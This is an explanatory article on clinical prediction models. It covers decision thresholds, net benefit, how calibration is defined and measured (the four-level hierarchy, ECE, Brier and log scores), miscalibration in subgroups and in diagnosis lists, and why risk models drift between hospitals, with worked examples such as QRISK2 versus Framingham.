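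If a doctor had to decide at once whether to treat, with no other information, the decision would be the same for both patients, because the average result depends only on the best single estimate. But records of another fifty people like patient B might move B's estimate to 20% or 80%, while fifty more like patient A would hardly change A's. Patient A's remaining uncertainty is chance, since people with identical findings can turn out differently, whereas most of patient B's comes from lack of knowledge. Patient B's doctor therefore has more reason to give weight to other evidence, such as a specialist's opinion.

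*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report the uncertainty in their models' risk estimates, which most models leave out. CRASH, a calculator for patients with head injuries, does include it. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%.

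A wide interval can be acceptable if every value in it supports the same decision. In the UK and elsewhere, doctors typically consider statins when a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke reaches about 10%. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* points out that an interval from 30% to 95% might then be acceptable, because all of it is above 10%. A narrower interval, from 5% to 30%, might not be acceptable, because it includes values on both sides of 10%.

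Uncertainty can also shift the estimate itself. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but averaging over all the plausible versions of the equation gives 4.7%, which changes the recommendation. The change matters little, though, because a man whose risk is very close to his own cut-off should be nearly indifferent between the two choices.

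A more serious problem is that the usual intervals cover only part of the uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models, each on 10,000 partly artificial records, to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumor was malignant, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models differed in statistical method, the definitions of measurements, the handling of missing data, the hospital that supplied the data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö) and the random sample of patients. When only the random sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 4 percentage points on average. When everything varied, they spanned 39 points on average, and for one patient they spanned 99. The models still distinguished malignant from benign tumors very well, with an average AUROC above 0.9.

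Some of that spread is avoidable, for example if a hospital in Leuven uses a model trained on its own patients. But a doctor normally sees the output of only one model and cannot know what an equally good one would have produced. At a 10% cut-off for surgery, an average of 11% of the models led to a different decision from the majority for a given patient. Barreñada and colleagues still think such models are worth using, because a decision rule can improve results across many patients even when the individual estimates are unreliable.

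### The probability at which to act

On *Jeopardy!*, a right answer wins as much as a wrong one loses, so if nothing else mattered, Watson should have answered whenever its confidence was above 50%. In treatment decisions, the benefit of being right rarely equals the harm of being wrong. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the general rule in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it.

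Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has the condition, meaning how much better off that patient is with treatment than without it. Let *H* be the harm of treating a patient who does not have the condition. Both must be in the same units, such as months of healthy life. If the probability of the condition is *p*, then

average gain from treating = p × B − (1 − p) × H

Treating is the better choice when this is above zero:

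p × B > (1 − p) × H

p × (B + H) > H

p > H ÷ (B + H)

The last expression is the decision threshold. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is H ÷ (9H + H), or 10%. If benefit and harm are equal, as on *Jeopardy!*, the threshold is 50%.

Thresholds for action in medicine are often low. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* considers patients who may have a pulmonary embolism but are allergic to the dye used in the definitive scan. Many physicians said they would start blood thinners at a probability of only 5–10%. They were implicitly valuing the benefit of treating a patient with an embolism at 9 to 19 times the harm of treating a patient without one. For antibiotics against pneumonia, the threshold may also be below 10%. UK guidelines treat a 3% risk of cancer as high, according to *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*. If 3% is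 the threshold for investigation, the benefit of investigating someone with cancer must be about 32 times the harm of investigating someone without it.

Software can estimate *p*, but *B* and *H* depend partly on what the patient wants. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare a man with school-age children, who very much wants to find any lethal prostate cancer early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. The two men could reasonably make different choices at the same 8% risk. Fitzgerald notes that Watson would have no information about how much risk a patient is willing to take, and Chase concluded that decisions come from the patient, not the computer.

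Doctors can also order another test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the chance of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result could change the decision. If a patient has a 42% chance of embolism and can't have the scan, a negative result on the D-dimer test described earlier would still leave a 17% chance. A doctor whose treatment threshold is 10% would give blood thinners whatever the result, so the test would be pointless.

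### Net benefit

The same reasoning can show whether a model or test does more good than harm across a whole group of patients. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For *n* patients and a decision threshold *t*,

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The last fraction equals H ÷ B, so it converts the harm of a false positive into the same units as the benefit of a true positive. At a 10% threshold it is 1/9, so the harm of nine unnecessary interventions cancels out the benefit of one useful one.

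Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical group of men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Ten percent have high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. A second test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 such men, the test correctly flags 40 of the 100 with cancer and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is

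40/1,000 − 90/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.03

This is as good as finding 30 cancers per 1,000 men without any unnecessary biopsies. A doctor could also offer a biopsy to all of the men or to none, so the test has to beat both policies. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 men at three thresholds.

| Decision threshold | Biopsy only men who test positive | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
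| 5% | 35 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 18 | −125 | 0 |

At a 5% threshold, it is best to ignore the test and biopsy everyone, because the test misses 60 of the 100 cancers and a man with that threshold cares a great deal about missing one. Using the test becomes better than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 7%. The test's accuracy is the same in every row, so doctors can't decide whether to use it from accuracy alone.

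### Probability and urgency in a list

Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* that Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 model assumes the patient either has one particular illness or does not. A differential diagnosis contains several illnesses, each with its own threshold.

Suppose a list for a patient with chest pain gives acid reflux 60% and a torn aorta 5%. The values that follow are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Treating reflux brings a benefit of 2 units if the patient has it and a harm of 0.5 if not, so the threshold is 20%. Scanning the aorta brings a benefit of 99 units if it is torn and a harm of 1 if it is not, so the threshold is 1%. Both diagnoses are above their thresholds, but the average gains differ:

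reflux treatment: 0.60 × 2 − 0.40 × 0.5 = 1.0

aortic scan: 0.05 × 99 − 0.95 × 1 = 4.0

The scan is worth four times as much, although a torn aorta is one-twelfth as likely. A list ordered by probability would therefore put reflux first, even though the doctor should act on the aorta first. The same values don't justify scanning everyone, because only about one in 980 emergency patients with chest pain has a torn aorta, which is far below the 1% threshold.

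The probability of one diagnosis on a list can also change the threshold for treating another. Suppose that blood thinners bring a benefit of 9 units in a patient with a heart attack, a harm of 50 in a patient with a torn aorta and a harm of 1 in other patients. If none of the patients without a heart attack has a torn aorta, the threshold for giving the drugs is a 10% probability of a heart attack. If 2% of them have a torn aorta, the average harm nearly doubles and the threshold rises to 18%. If 20% have one, it rises to 55%. A doctor who looks only at the probability of a heart attack could give the drugs to a patient who should have had a scan first.

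The percentages on a list of diagnoses should add up to 100% only if no patient can have two of the diagnoses at once and the list includes "none of these". Watson's three successive answers don't meet the first condition, because Lyme disease and Behçet's disease can both cause uveitis. A patient could have a 90% chance of uveitis and a 60% chance of Lyme disease.

The second condition is easier to overlook. Rescaling confidences to add up to 100%, as WatsonPaths did, is reasonable for an exam question with exactly one right option, but a patient's disease may not be on the list. If five diagnoses have true probabilities of 30%, 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%, there is a 50% chance that the patient has something else. Rescaling the five to 100% doubles each of them, so a 5% chance of a torn aorta becomes 10%. For the triage lists that o1 wrote in the emergency-department experiment, an accurate "none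 of these" would have averaged about 33%. Percentages that left it out and added up to 100% would have been, overall, about one and a half times as high as they should have been.

### Why a ranking is not enough

Vickers and colleagues also describe a prostate cancer model with an AUROC of 0.79. Compared with giving everyone a biopsy, giving one only to men whose predicted risk is at least 10% would do as much good as sparing about 40 in every 100 men an unnecessary biopsy without missing any high-grade cancers. They then imagine dividing every prediction by ten. The AUROC stays the same, but no prediction can exceed 10%, so practically nobody gets a biopsy and the net benefit falls to zero.

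Real models can fail in the same way. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate biopsy model that had a lower net benefit than giving a biopsy to all the men at elevated risk, because the model underestimated their risk of cancer.

A ranking is enough when the number of actions is fixed. If a radiology department has ten scans available today, it can give them to the ten patients with the highest scores. But the scores won't show whether the tenth patient needs a scan, or whether the eleventh, who doesn't get one, has a torn aorta. A doctor also can't use them to weigh one disease against another, such as reflux against a torn aorta, because that calculation needs probabilities. A hospital could turn a score into a probability by checking what fraction of its past patients with that score had the disease, which is the basic idea of calibration.

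To guide a decision, the number has to be the probability of a named condition among patients like this one, and the doctor needs a threshold to compare it with. The number also has to be accurate enough to fall on the correct side of that threshold. If the threshold is 10%, reporting a true 12% as 8% reverses the decision, but reporting a true 60% as 90% doesn't change it. The same number may have to serve several decisions. If antibiotics for Lyme disease are worth giving at 10%, Watson's patient should get them whether the true probability is 73% or 30%. But the doctor must also decide whether to keep looking for Behçet's disease, which can cause blindness and needs different treatment, and the difference between 73% and 30% could matter a great deal for that decision.

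## What calibration is and how it is measured

There are several ways to check whether a model is calibrated, and a model can pass one and fail another.

Suppose three models estimate the probability of a disease for each of 1,000 patients at a clinic, 100 of whom have it.

| | 200 higher-risk patients (80 ill) | 800 lower-risk patients (20 ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 40% | 2.5% |
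| Model C | 80% | 5% |
| True share ill | 40% | 2.5% |

A model that gives every patient a 10% chance of being ill is calibrated if 10% of them are ill. But it's useless for choosing whom to treat, because they all get the same score.

Model C's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, but it puts patients in the same order as Model B, so the two have the same AUROC. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one. The ill patient has the higher probability in 80 × 780 = 62,400 pairs, and the two tie in 25,200, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (62,400 + 12,600) ÷ 90,000, or 0.83. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a comparison of methods for predicting deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein), found that calibration could differ substantially between real models with similar AUROCs.

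### Four levels of calibration

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the share of patients who are ill. Models A and B meet this requirement because both average 10%. Model C averages 20%, so it predicts 200 cases where there are 100. A model can pass this test and still be badly wrong. For example, a model that gave the higher-risk patients 0% and the lower-risk patients 12.5% would also average 10%.

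A model can also be poorly calibrated while ranking patients very well. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Among 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

Weak calibration adds a check on how spread out the predictions are. Statisticians convert each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and fit a straight line:

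log-odds of being ill = a + b × log-odds predicted by the model

The calibration slope is *b*, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk on average.

Model C has an intercept of −1.56 and a slope of 0.75. Correcting only the intercept would change its predictions of 80% and 5% to about 46% and 1.1%. The new predictions average 10%, as they should, but are still too far apart. Correcting the slope as well gives 40% and 2.5%, the same predictions as Model B. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a real model with both faults. It predicted coronary artery disease in patients with chest pain, and among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck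 its intercept was −1.04 and its slope 0.63.

The intercept and slope can both be perfect even when the predicted probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model predicts probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80% for three equal-sized groups, and the true rates are 30%, 30% and 90%. The intercept is exactly 0 and the slope is 1, but every prediction is off by at least 10 percentage points.

When people call a model calibrated, they usually mean that it has moderate calibration. This means that, for every predicted probability, the share of patients with that prediction who are ill matches it. Researchers check this by drawing a calibration curve, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Few patients get exactly the same prediction, so researchers have to group patients with similar predictions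 or fit a smooth curve to the data.

In the hierarchy paper, Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a reliable calibration curve, or 100 of each for the intercept and slope alone. Torn aortas are so rare that a hospital would need records of roughly 196,000 emergency patients with chest pain to find 200 cases.

A strongly calibrated model gives the right probability for every combination of its inputs. To see how hard that is, Van Calster and colleagues simulated a disease that depended on four inputs with three possible values each, giving 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations occurred only once, so the observed share of patients with the disease in each of those was either 0% or 100%. Even a model of the correct form, built on 10,000 patients and tested on 10,000 more, was not strongly calibrated. The model came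 close only when they used 10 million patients for each step.

Real data make this even harder because nobody knows the correct form of the model, and there may not be one. The model would need to capture every curved relationship and every interaction between two inputs, and measurement errors in the inputs distort the result. With continuous inputs such as blood pressure, there can be as many combinations of values as patients, so nobody could check them all.

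The definition also covers only the inputs that a model uses. Model A uses none, so it meets even this definition, which shows that no level of calibration is enough to make a model useful.

### What moderate calibration guarantees

Van Calster and colleagues proved that, at every decision threshold, following a moderately calibrated model does no more harm on average than either treating everyone or treating no one.

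If the model is moderately calibrated, a share *p* of the patients with a prediction of *p* are ill. By the treatment formula from the previous section, the average gain from treating them is p × B − (1 − p) × H, which is positive above the threshold and negative below it. A doctor who follows the model therefore treats only groups that benefit on average and leaves out only groups that treatment would harm on average. The average result is at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one.

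The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 patients for the three models.

| Decision threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 72 | 76 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 50 | 50 | −125 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −40 | −800 | 0 |

Model A always matches the better of the two simple policies, so using it does no harm but adds no benefit. At a 20% threshold, Model C is as good as Model B because both put the same 200 patients above the threshold. At a 50% threshold, a doctor following Model C would still treat those 200 patients, even though 120 of them are healthy, and would do better to ignore the model.

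The guarantee is relative to two crude policies, not to a doctor's own judgment, and it holds only on average, in a population where the model is calibrated. A model can also be useful without being calibrated. Although ADNEX underestimated the risk of cancer, it had a higher net benefit than either policy at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range Van Calster and colleagues considered reasonable.

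### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers often reduce a calibration curve to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of patients who are ill:

ECE = Σ (patients in bin ÷ all patients) × |average prediction − share ill|

For Model C, this is

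0.2 × |0.80 − 0.40| + 0.8 × |0.05 − 0.025| = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10

Its predictions are off by an average of 10 percentage points. Models A and B both have an ECE of 0, so ECE can't distinguish a useful model from a useless one.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a similar result for Jais, one of the two language models it tested. Jais was only about seven percentage points more accurate than chance on medical questions in Arabic. Rescaling its probabilities with a single number removed most of its calibration error but did not make its answers more accurate.

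The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a fourth model gives 35% to 100 of the higher-risk patients, of whom 50 are ill, and 45% to the other 100, of whom 30 are ill. Its predictions for the 800 lower-risk patients are correct. If one bin runs from 30% to 50%, the average prediction in it is 40% and the share ill is 40%, so the ECE is 0. If the bins are 30–40% and 40–50%, each is off by 15 points and the ECE is 0.03. In the wide bin the errors cancel out, so the ECE doesn't reveal them, or that the model gave the lower prediction to the group with more illness.

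*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that ECE can also be misleading for rare diseases, because a small probability can be many times too low and still add almost nothing to the average. If a model gives 0.1% for a torn aorta when the true probability is 2%, the error adds less than 0.02 to the ECE. But the threshold for a scan in the earlier example was 1%, so patients who need a scan wouldn't get one.

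Small samples, by contrast, tend to make ECE too high. If a model correctly gives 40% to ten patients, exactly four will be ill only about a quarter of the time. On average the observed share will differ from 40% by about 12 points, and because ECE ignores the direction of errors, these chance differences can't cancel out between bins. With 1,000 patients the average difference would be about 1.2 points. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, show the same problem in the integrated calibration index, a version of ECE that uses a smooth curve instead of bins. At one point on their example curve, the true error was 1 percentage point but the estimate averaged 2.5. The corrections they propose help most when the sample is small and the model is nearly calibrated.

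A single number also can't show whether a model's predictions are too high or too low, so Van Calster and colleagues treat the calibration plot, with its margin of error, as the main tool. They advise against the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which gives only a P value. The test may miss serious miscalibration in a small study and flag a trivial error in a very large one.

### Scores that reward the true probability

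The Brier score measures ranking and calibration together. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. Lower scores are better. For Model C it is

(80 × 0.2² + 120 × 0.8² + 20 × 0.95² + 780 × 0.05²) ÷ 1,000 = 0.10

The logarithmic score, another common choice, averages −ln(q), where *q* is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better, and a model that gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite score.

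| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| Model B | 0.83 | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.228 |
| Model C | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.311 |

Both scores put Model B first, and this is no accident. They are proper scoring rules, which means that nobody can expect to improve their score by giving a probability other than the true one. To see why, suppose a patient's true probability of illness is *p* and the model gives *q*. The expected Brier score is

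p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term comes from chance, so the prediction doesn't affect it. The term (q − p)² is smallest when q = p, so the best prediction is the true probability. The same algebra explains why Model C scores worse than Model B. The difference is Model C's average squared calibration error, 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0325.

For the logarithmic score, the expected value is

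−p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

Its slope with respect to *q* is −p ÷ q + (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q), which is zero only when q = p.

Some reasonable-looking scores do not have this property. If the score were the plain difference between prediction and outcome, without squaring, its expected value would be

p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q = p + q × (1 − 2p)

This is smallest at q = 0 when *p* is below 50% and at q = 1 when *p* is above 50%, so a developer who chose models by this score would reward extreme overconfidence. The share of patients classified correctly is also a poor guide at most thresholds. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its Brier score improved, but it classified fewer patients correctly at the 10% threshold that doctors often use. AUROC and the confidence-weighted score IBM used for WatsonPaths depend only on how predictions are ordered by confidence, so exaggeration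 that preserves the order neither raises nor lowers them.

Model C is worse than Model A by the Brier score but slightly better by the logarithmic score, though both scores are proper. A proper score guarantees only that no forecasts score better on average than the true probabilities. This isn't enough to determine whether a model with exaggerated but informative probabilities is better than one that is calibrated but uninformative. That depends on the decision, because Model C is much more useful than Model A at a 20% threshold but worse at 50%.

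Brier scores are also hard to compare between diseases, because they depend on prevalence. A model that gives every patient the prevalence as their predicted risk scores 0.09 when 10% of patients are ill and 0.25 when half are. One remedy is to divide a model's score by that baseline and subtract the result from 1. Model A then gets 0, Model B 0.25 and Model C −0.11.

### QRISK2 and Framingham

*Calibration*, by Van Calster and colleagues, illustrates the harm of overestimating risk with two models of a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease: QRISK2, developed on British patients, and the American Framingham equation, as adapted by NICE, which issues treatment guidelines in England. The models have similar AUROCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham. At a threshold of 20%, however, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would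 select 206.

The numbers come from *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012), a study of two million patients. The 0.776 is Framingham's AUROC for women. For men it was 0.750, so the two models' AUROCs weren't quite as close as the example suggests, and QRISK2 was slightly better at ranking men as well as better calibrated.

Even so, most of the difference in the number of men selected comes from calibration, as other figures from Collins and Altman show. Of every 1,000 men, 54 had a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, during the study.

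| | Men selected per 1,000 | Men selected who had an event |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK2, threshold 20% | 110 | 18 |
| QRISK2, threshold 15% | 191 | 27 |
| Framingham, threshold 20% | 206 | 27 |

Framingham overestimated men's risk by about 5 percentage points at all ages, so a doctor using its 20% threshold was in effect treating men whose actual risk was about 15% or higher. Lowering the QRISK2 threshold to 15% finds the same number of events as Framingham at 20% and selects only 15 fewer men. That difference is roughly the effect of Framingham's weaker ranking of men by risk.

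Framingham found nine more men who went on to have an event, but it selected 96 more men to do so, which is too many for a doctor who believes that treatment is worthwhile only above a 20% risk. Collins and Altman put QRISK2's advantage in net benefit at five extra cases per 1,000 men, with no increase in unnecessary treatment. A doctor might reasonably want to treat men at 15%, and UK practice has since moved to about 10%, but a lower threshold should be a deliberate choice about benefits and harms rather than the result of a model's error.

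### Calibrated overall but not for women

Model B's risk estimate of 2.5% is correct for the 800 lower-risk patients as a whole. Suppose that 16 of the 400 women in this group are ill, and 4 of the 400 men. The women's true risk is then 4% and the men's 1%. If the threshold for further tests is 3%, the model wrongly excludes all 400 women from testing.

Suppose also that the higher-risk group contains 100 women, 50 of them ill, and 100 men, 30 of them ill. At the 3% threshold, following Model B gives the 500 women a net benefit equivalent to finding about 48 cases with no false positives. Testing all the women would give about 53. The model therefore harms women compared with testing them all, even though it is moderately calibrated for the clinic as a whole. The guarantee still holds for all 1,000 patients combined because the men gain more than the women lose.

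Calibration errors that affect a small group of patients are even easier to miss. If a group makes up 5% of patients and the model's confidence for them is off by 20 percentage points, this adds at most 0.01 to the overall ECE when the model is perfectly calibrated for everyone else.

A model with good overall calibration can still be poorly calibrated for some groups of patients, and QRISK2 is an example. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* compared its predictions with risks estimated from British patient records. On average, the two agreed for people under 65, but QRISK2's predictions were 2.2 percentage points too high for people aged 65 and over. The differences were also larger for some ethnic groups and for people with diabetes.

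Researchers can look for such errors by drawing a separate calibration curve for each group. Comparing AUROCs is less informative, because a group whose members all have similar risks will tend to have a lower AUROC even if every predicted risk is correct. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review of 48 studies of fertility treatment, makes this point and finds that none of the studies reported calibration within subgroups.

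The upward bias in ECE is greatest in the smallest subgroups. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that a model equally well calibrated for everyone will therefore tend to look worse for a small minority. There is also no natural place to stop dividing patients into subgroups. A model could be calibrated for women and for people over 65 but not for women over 65, and finer divisions soon leave too few patients to test.

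### Calibrated for the top answer but not the rest of the list

Suppose a language model gives the same list of diagnoses for 1,000 patients with chest pain: heart attack 60%, acid reflux 39.5% and torn aorta 0.5%. Of these patients, 600 had a heart attack, 370 had reflux and 30 had a torn aorta. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, but the probability of a torn aorta is one-sixth of what it should be. It falls below the 1% threshold for a scan, so a doctor who relied on the list would miss all 30 torn aortas.

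The usual test would miss this error. For a system that chooses among several answers, researchers normally calculate ECE from the highest probability on each list and check how often that answer is right. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines this as top-class calibration. Top-class calibration is enough if a program will act only on its first answer. A doctor, however, might reject the first diagnosis because of something that isn't in the notes, and then the probabilities of the other diagnoses matter a great deal.

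*DDX-TRACE* (2026), a set of diagnostic tests for models that read both text and images, requires four diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 100%. Some models included a plausible diagnosis but divided their confidence poorly among the alternatives. Although the test collects four probabilities, its calibration plots use only the highest.

Correcting the top probability doesn't necessarily help the others. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a correction that adjusts the top answer and then scales all the others up or down together. The study applied it to models that predict the next piece of a text, but a list of diagnoses would have the same limitation. If neither reflux nor a torn aorta is the top diagnosis, and reflux was 79 times as likely as a torn aorta before the correction, it is still 79 times as likely afterwards.

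One alternative is to calibrate each position on the list. *LAVA* (2025) uses GPT-5 to suggest up to five causes of death, then replaces its probabilities with one value for each rank, learned from earlier cases. These values can also vary with whether the model's confidence was high, medium or low. The method divides any remaining probability among unlisted causes in proportion to how common they are, so it doesn't assume the list is complete. But two different diseases with the same rank and confidence level get the same probability. Checking whether a 0.5% chance of a torn aorta is accurate would require finding the patients who were given about 0.5% for that disease, at any rank, and counting how many had it.

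### How often studies report calibration

*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,063 studies and identified a calibration assessment in only 36.2%. Among the 451 studies that reported an AUROC, 45.5% had one. The average AUROC in those 451 studies was 0.86, so many of the models ranked patients well, but more than half of the studies gave no evidence on whether the predicted outcome occurred in about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk.

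The proportion of studies that report checking calibration varies widely between fields. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), found such a check in 38 of 75 studies. The figure was 9 of 45 in *Before Sepsis Strikes*, which covers sepsis after major abdominal surgery, and 12 of 169 in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*. These counts include every study that reported a check, whatever the result, so the share of published models with good evidence of calibration is probably smaller.

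## Why risk scores lose their calibration between hospitals and over time

A model that passes a calibration check in one hospital can fail the same check in another, or in the same hospital two years later, even if nobody has changed the model. The simplest reason is that the disease is more common in one place than in the other.

### Where the disease is rarer

Suppose developers build a risk model at a referral hospital where 30% of patients have a disease. The model is well calibrated there, and it gives one patient a 60% chance of having the disease. A clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease then installs the model and sees a patient with the same findings. The model still gives 60%, but the right figure is about 16%.

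The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. In this form, Bayes' rule is

odds after the findings = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the findings are in people with the disease than in people without it. At the referral hospital, the odds of disease were 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43 before the findings and 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 after them, so the ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.43, or 3.5. At the clinic, the odds before the findings are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 0.184 after them, which is a probability of 0.184 ÷ 1.184, or 16%.

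The same correction works for every patient. It multiplies the model's odds by 0.053 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.12.

| Model's figure | Right figure at the clinic |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 60% | 16% |
| 90% | 53% |

The patients' ranking by risk stays the same, so the clinic would not see the problem in the model's AUROC. But a doctor who treats patients when their predicted risk is above 20% would treat the patient scored at 60%, whose true risk is below 20%.

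The correction assumes that the findings are as common among ill people at the clinic as at the hospital, and likewise among people without the disease. This is often untrue. General practitioners send people to a referral hospital because something looks wrong, so even those without the disease tend to have symptoms that resemble it. If the findings are much rarer among the clinic's patients without the disease, the likelihood ratio might be 10 instead of 3.5, and the correct probability of disease would be 34%.

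*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* concerns children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that can leave bulges in the heart's arteries. Larger bulges developed in 2.4% of the children in Suzhou and 9.7% of those in Fuzhou. The researchers corrected for this difference by changing only the model's intercept, the constant it adds to every patient's log-odds. Changing the intercept multiplies every patient's odds by the same number.

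### The Innsbruck test

The coronary artery disease model from the previous section shows how badly a correction for prevalence can go wrong. Its developers used 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centers, and 31% of them had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% did, yet the model's risks were much too high there. Correcting for the higher prevalence would have raised everyone's odds by about 75%, which would make sense only if the findings meant the same in both groups.

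Van Calster and colleagues give three numbers for the model's performance there:

- The AUROC was 0.69, so the model ranked patients only moderately well.
- The intercept was −1.04. Overall, the patients' odds of disease were about a third of what the model gave, so a prediction of 60% should typically have been about 35%.
- The slope was 0.63, so the model exaggerated the differences between patients. If it put one patient's odds at ten times another's, the true ratio was closer to four.

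These numbers don't show the cause. The model was a simple formula fitted to about 1,760 people with the disease, so it probably reflected few chance patterns in their data. Innsbruck's doctors may have selected patients for testing differently, or recorded the model's inputs differently.

Refitting the model, which means re-estimating the weight of every input from the Innsbruck patients, improved its calibration. However, the model is now fitted to Innsbruck's patients, so another hospital would have to check its calibration again.

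### The Leeds program

The abdominal pain program from Leeds had similar trouble much earlier. It used Bayes' rule to divide the probability among seven causes of sudden abdominal pain. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reported that the program was right for 91.8% of 304 patients, better than the hospital's most senior doctors. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a trial in eight British centers, with probabilities drawn from 6,000 patients in 13 countries. The program's top diagnosis was right in 68.2% of 5,739 cases.

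Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* gives two reasons why the program was hard to move to other hospitals. Hospitals have different referral policies, so the starting probabilities differ. Doctors in different places also understood the same terms differently. The Leeds team had tested every question and dropped those that clinicians interpreted inconsistently, but the problem came back elsewhere. If doctors in one town are quicker to record pain as "severe", the word is weaker evidence there.

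The fall from 91.8% to 68.2% overstates the effect of moving the system between hospitals. The later figure leaves out cases that doctors considered too obvious to enter, and including them raises it to over 70%. Two of the eight centers were in Leeds and supplied 44% of the patients in the test period. The figures also measure accuracy rather than calibration, although wrong starting probabilities would harm both.

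Doctors in the eight centers still improved. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. Much of the gain probably came from the structured form that doctors filled in, because accuracy rose to 56.7% among doctors who had the form without the computer.

### Chance patterns and different measurements

Overfitting happens when a model fits chance patterns in the developers' data. If ten past patients shared an unusual combination of findings and eight happened to be ill, a flexible model might give the next such patient an 80% chance of illness when the true chance is 50%. Errors like this make the predictions too extreme, so the calibration slope falls below 1 in new patients. The risk is greatest when developers use a very flexible method, such as a neural network, with many inputs and few patients.

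Developers can detect overfitting by testing the model on patients from their own hospital whose data they didn't use to build it. That test can't reveal a difference in prevalence, because the patients come from the same population. Van Calster and colleagues recommend simpler models for small datasets, or methods that shrink the weights of the inputs. If there is too little data, they consider it reasonable not to build a model.

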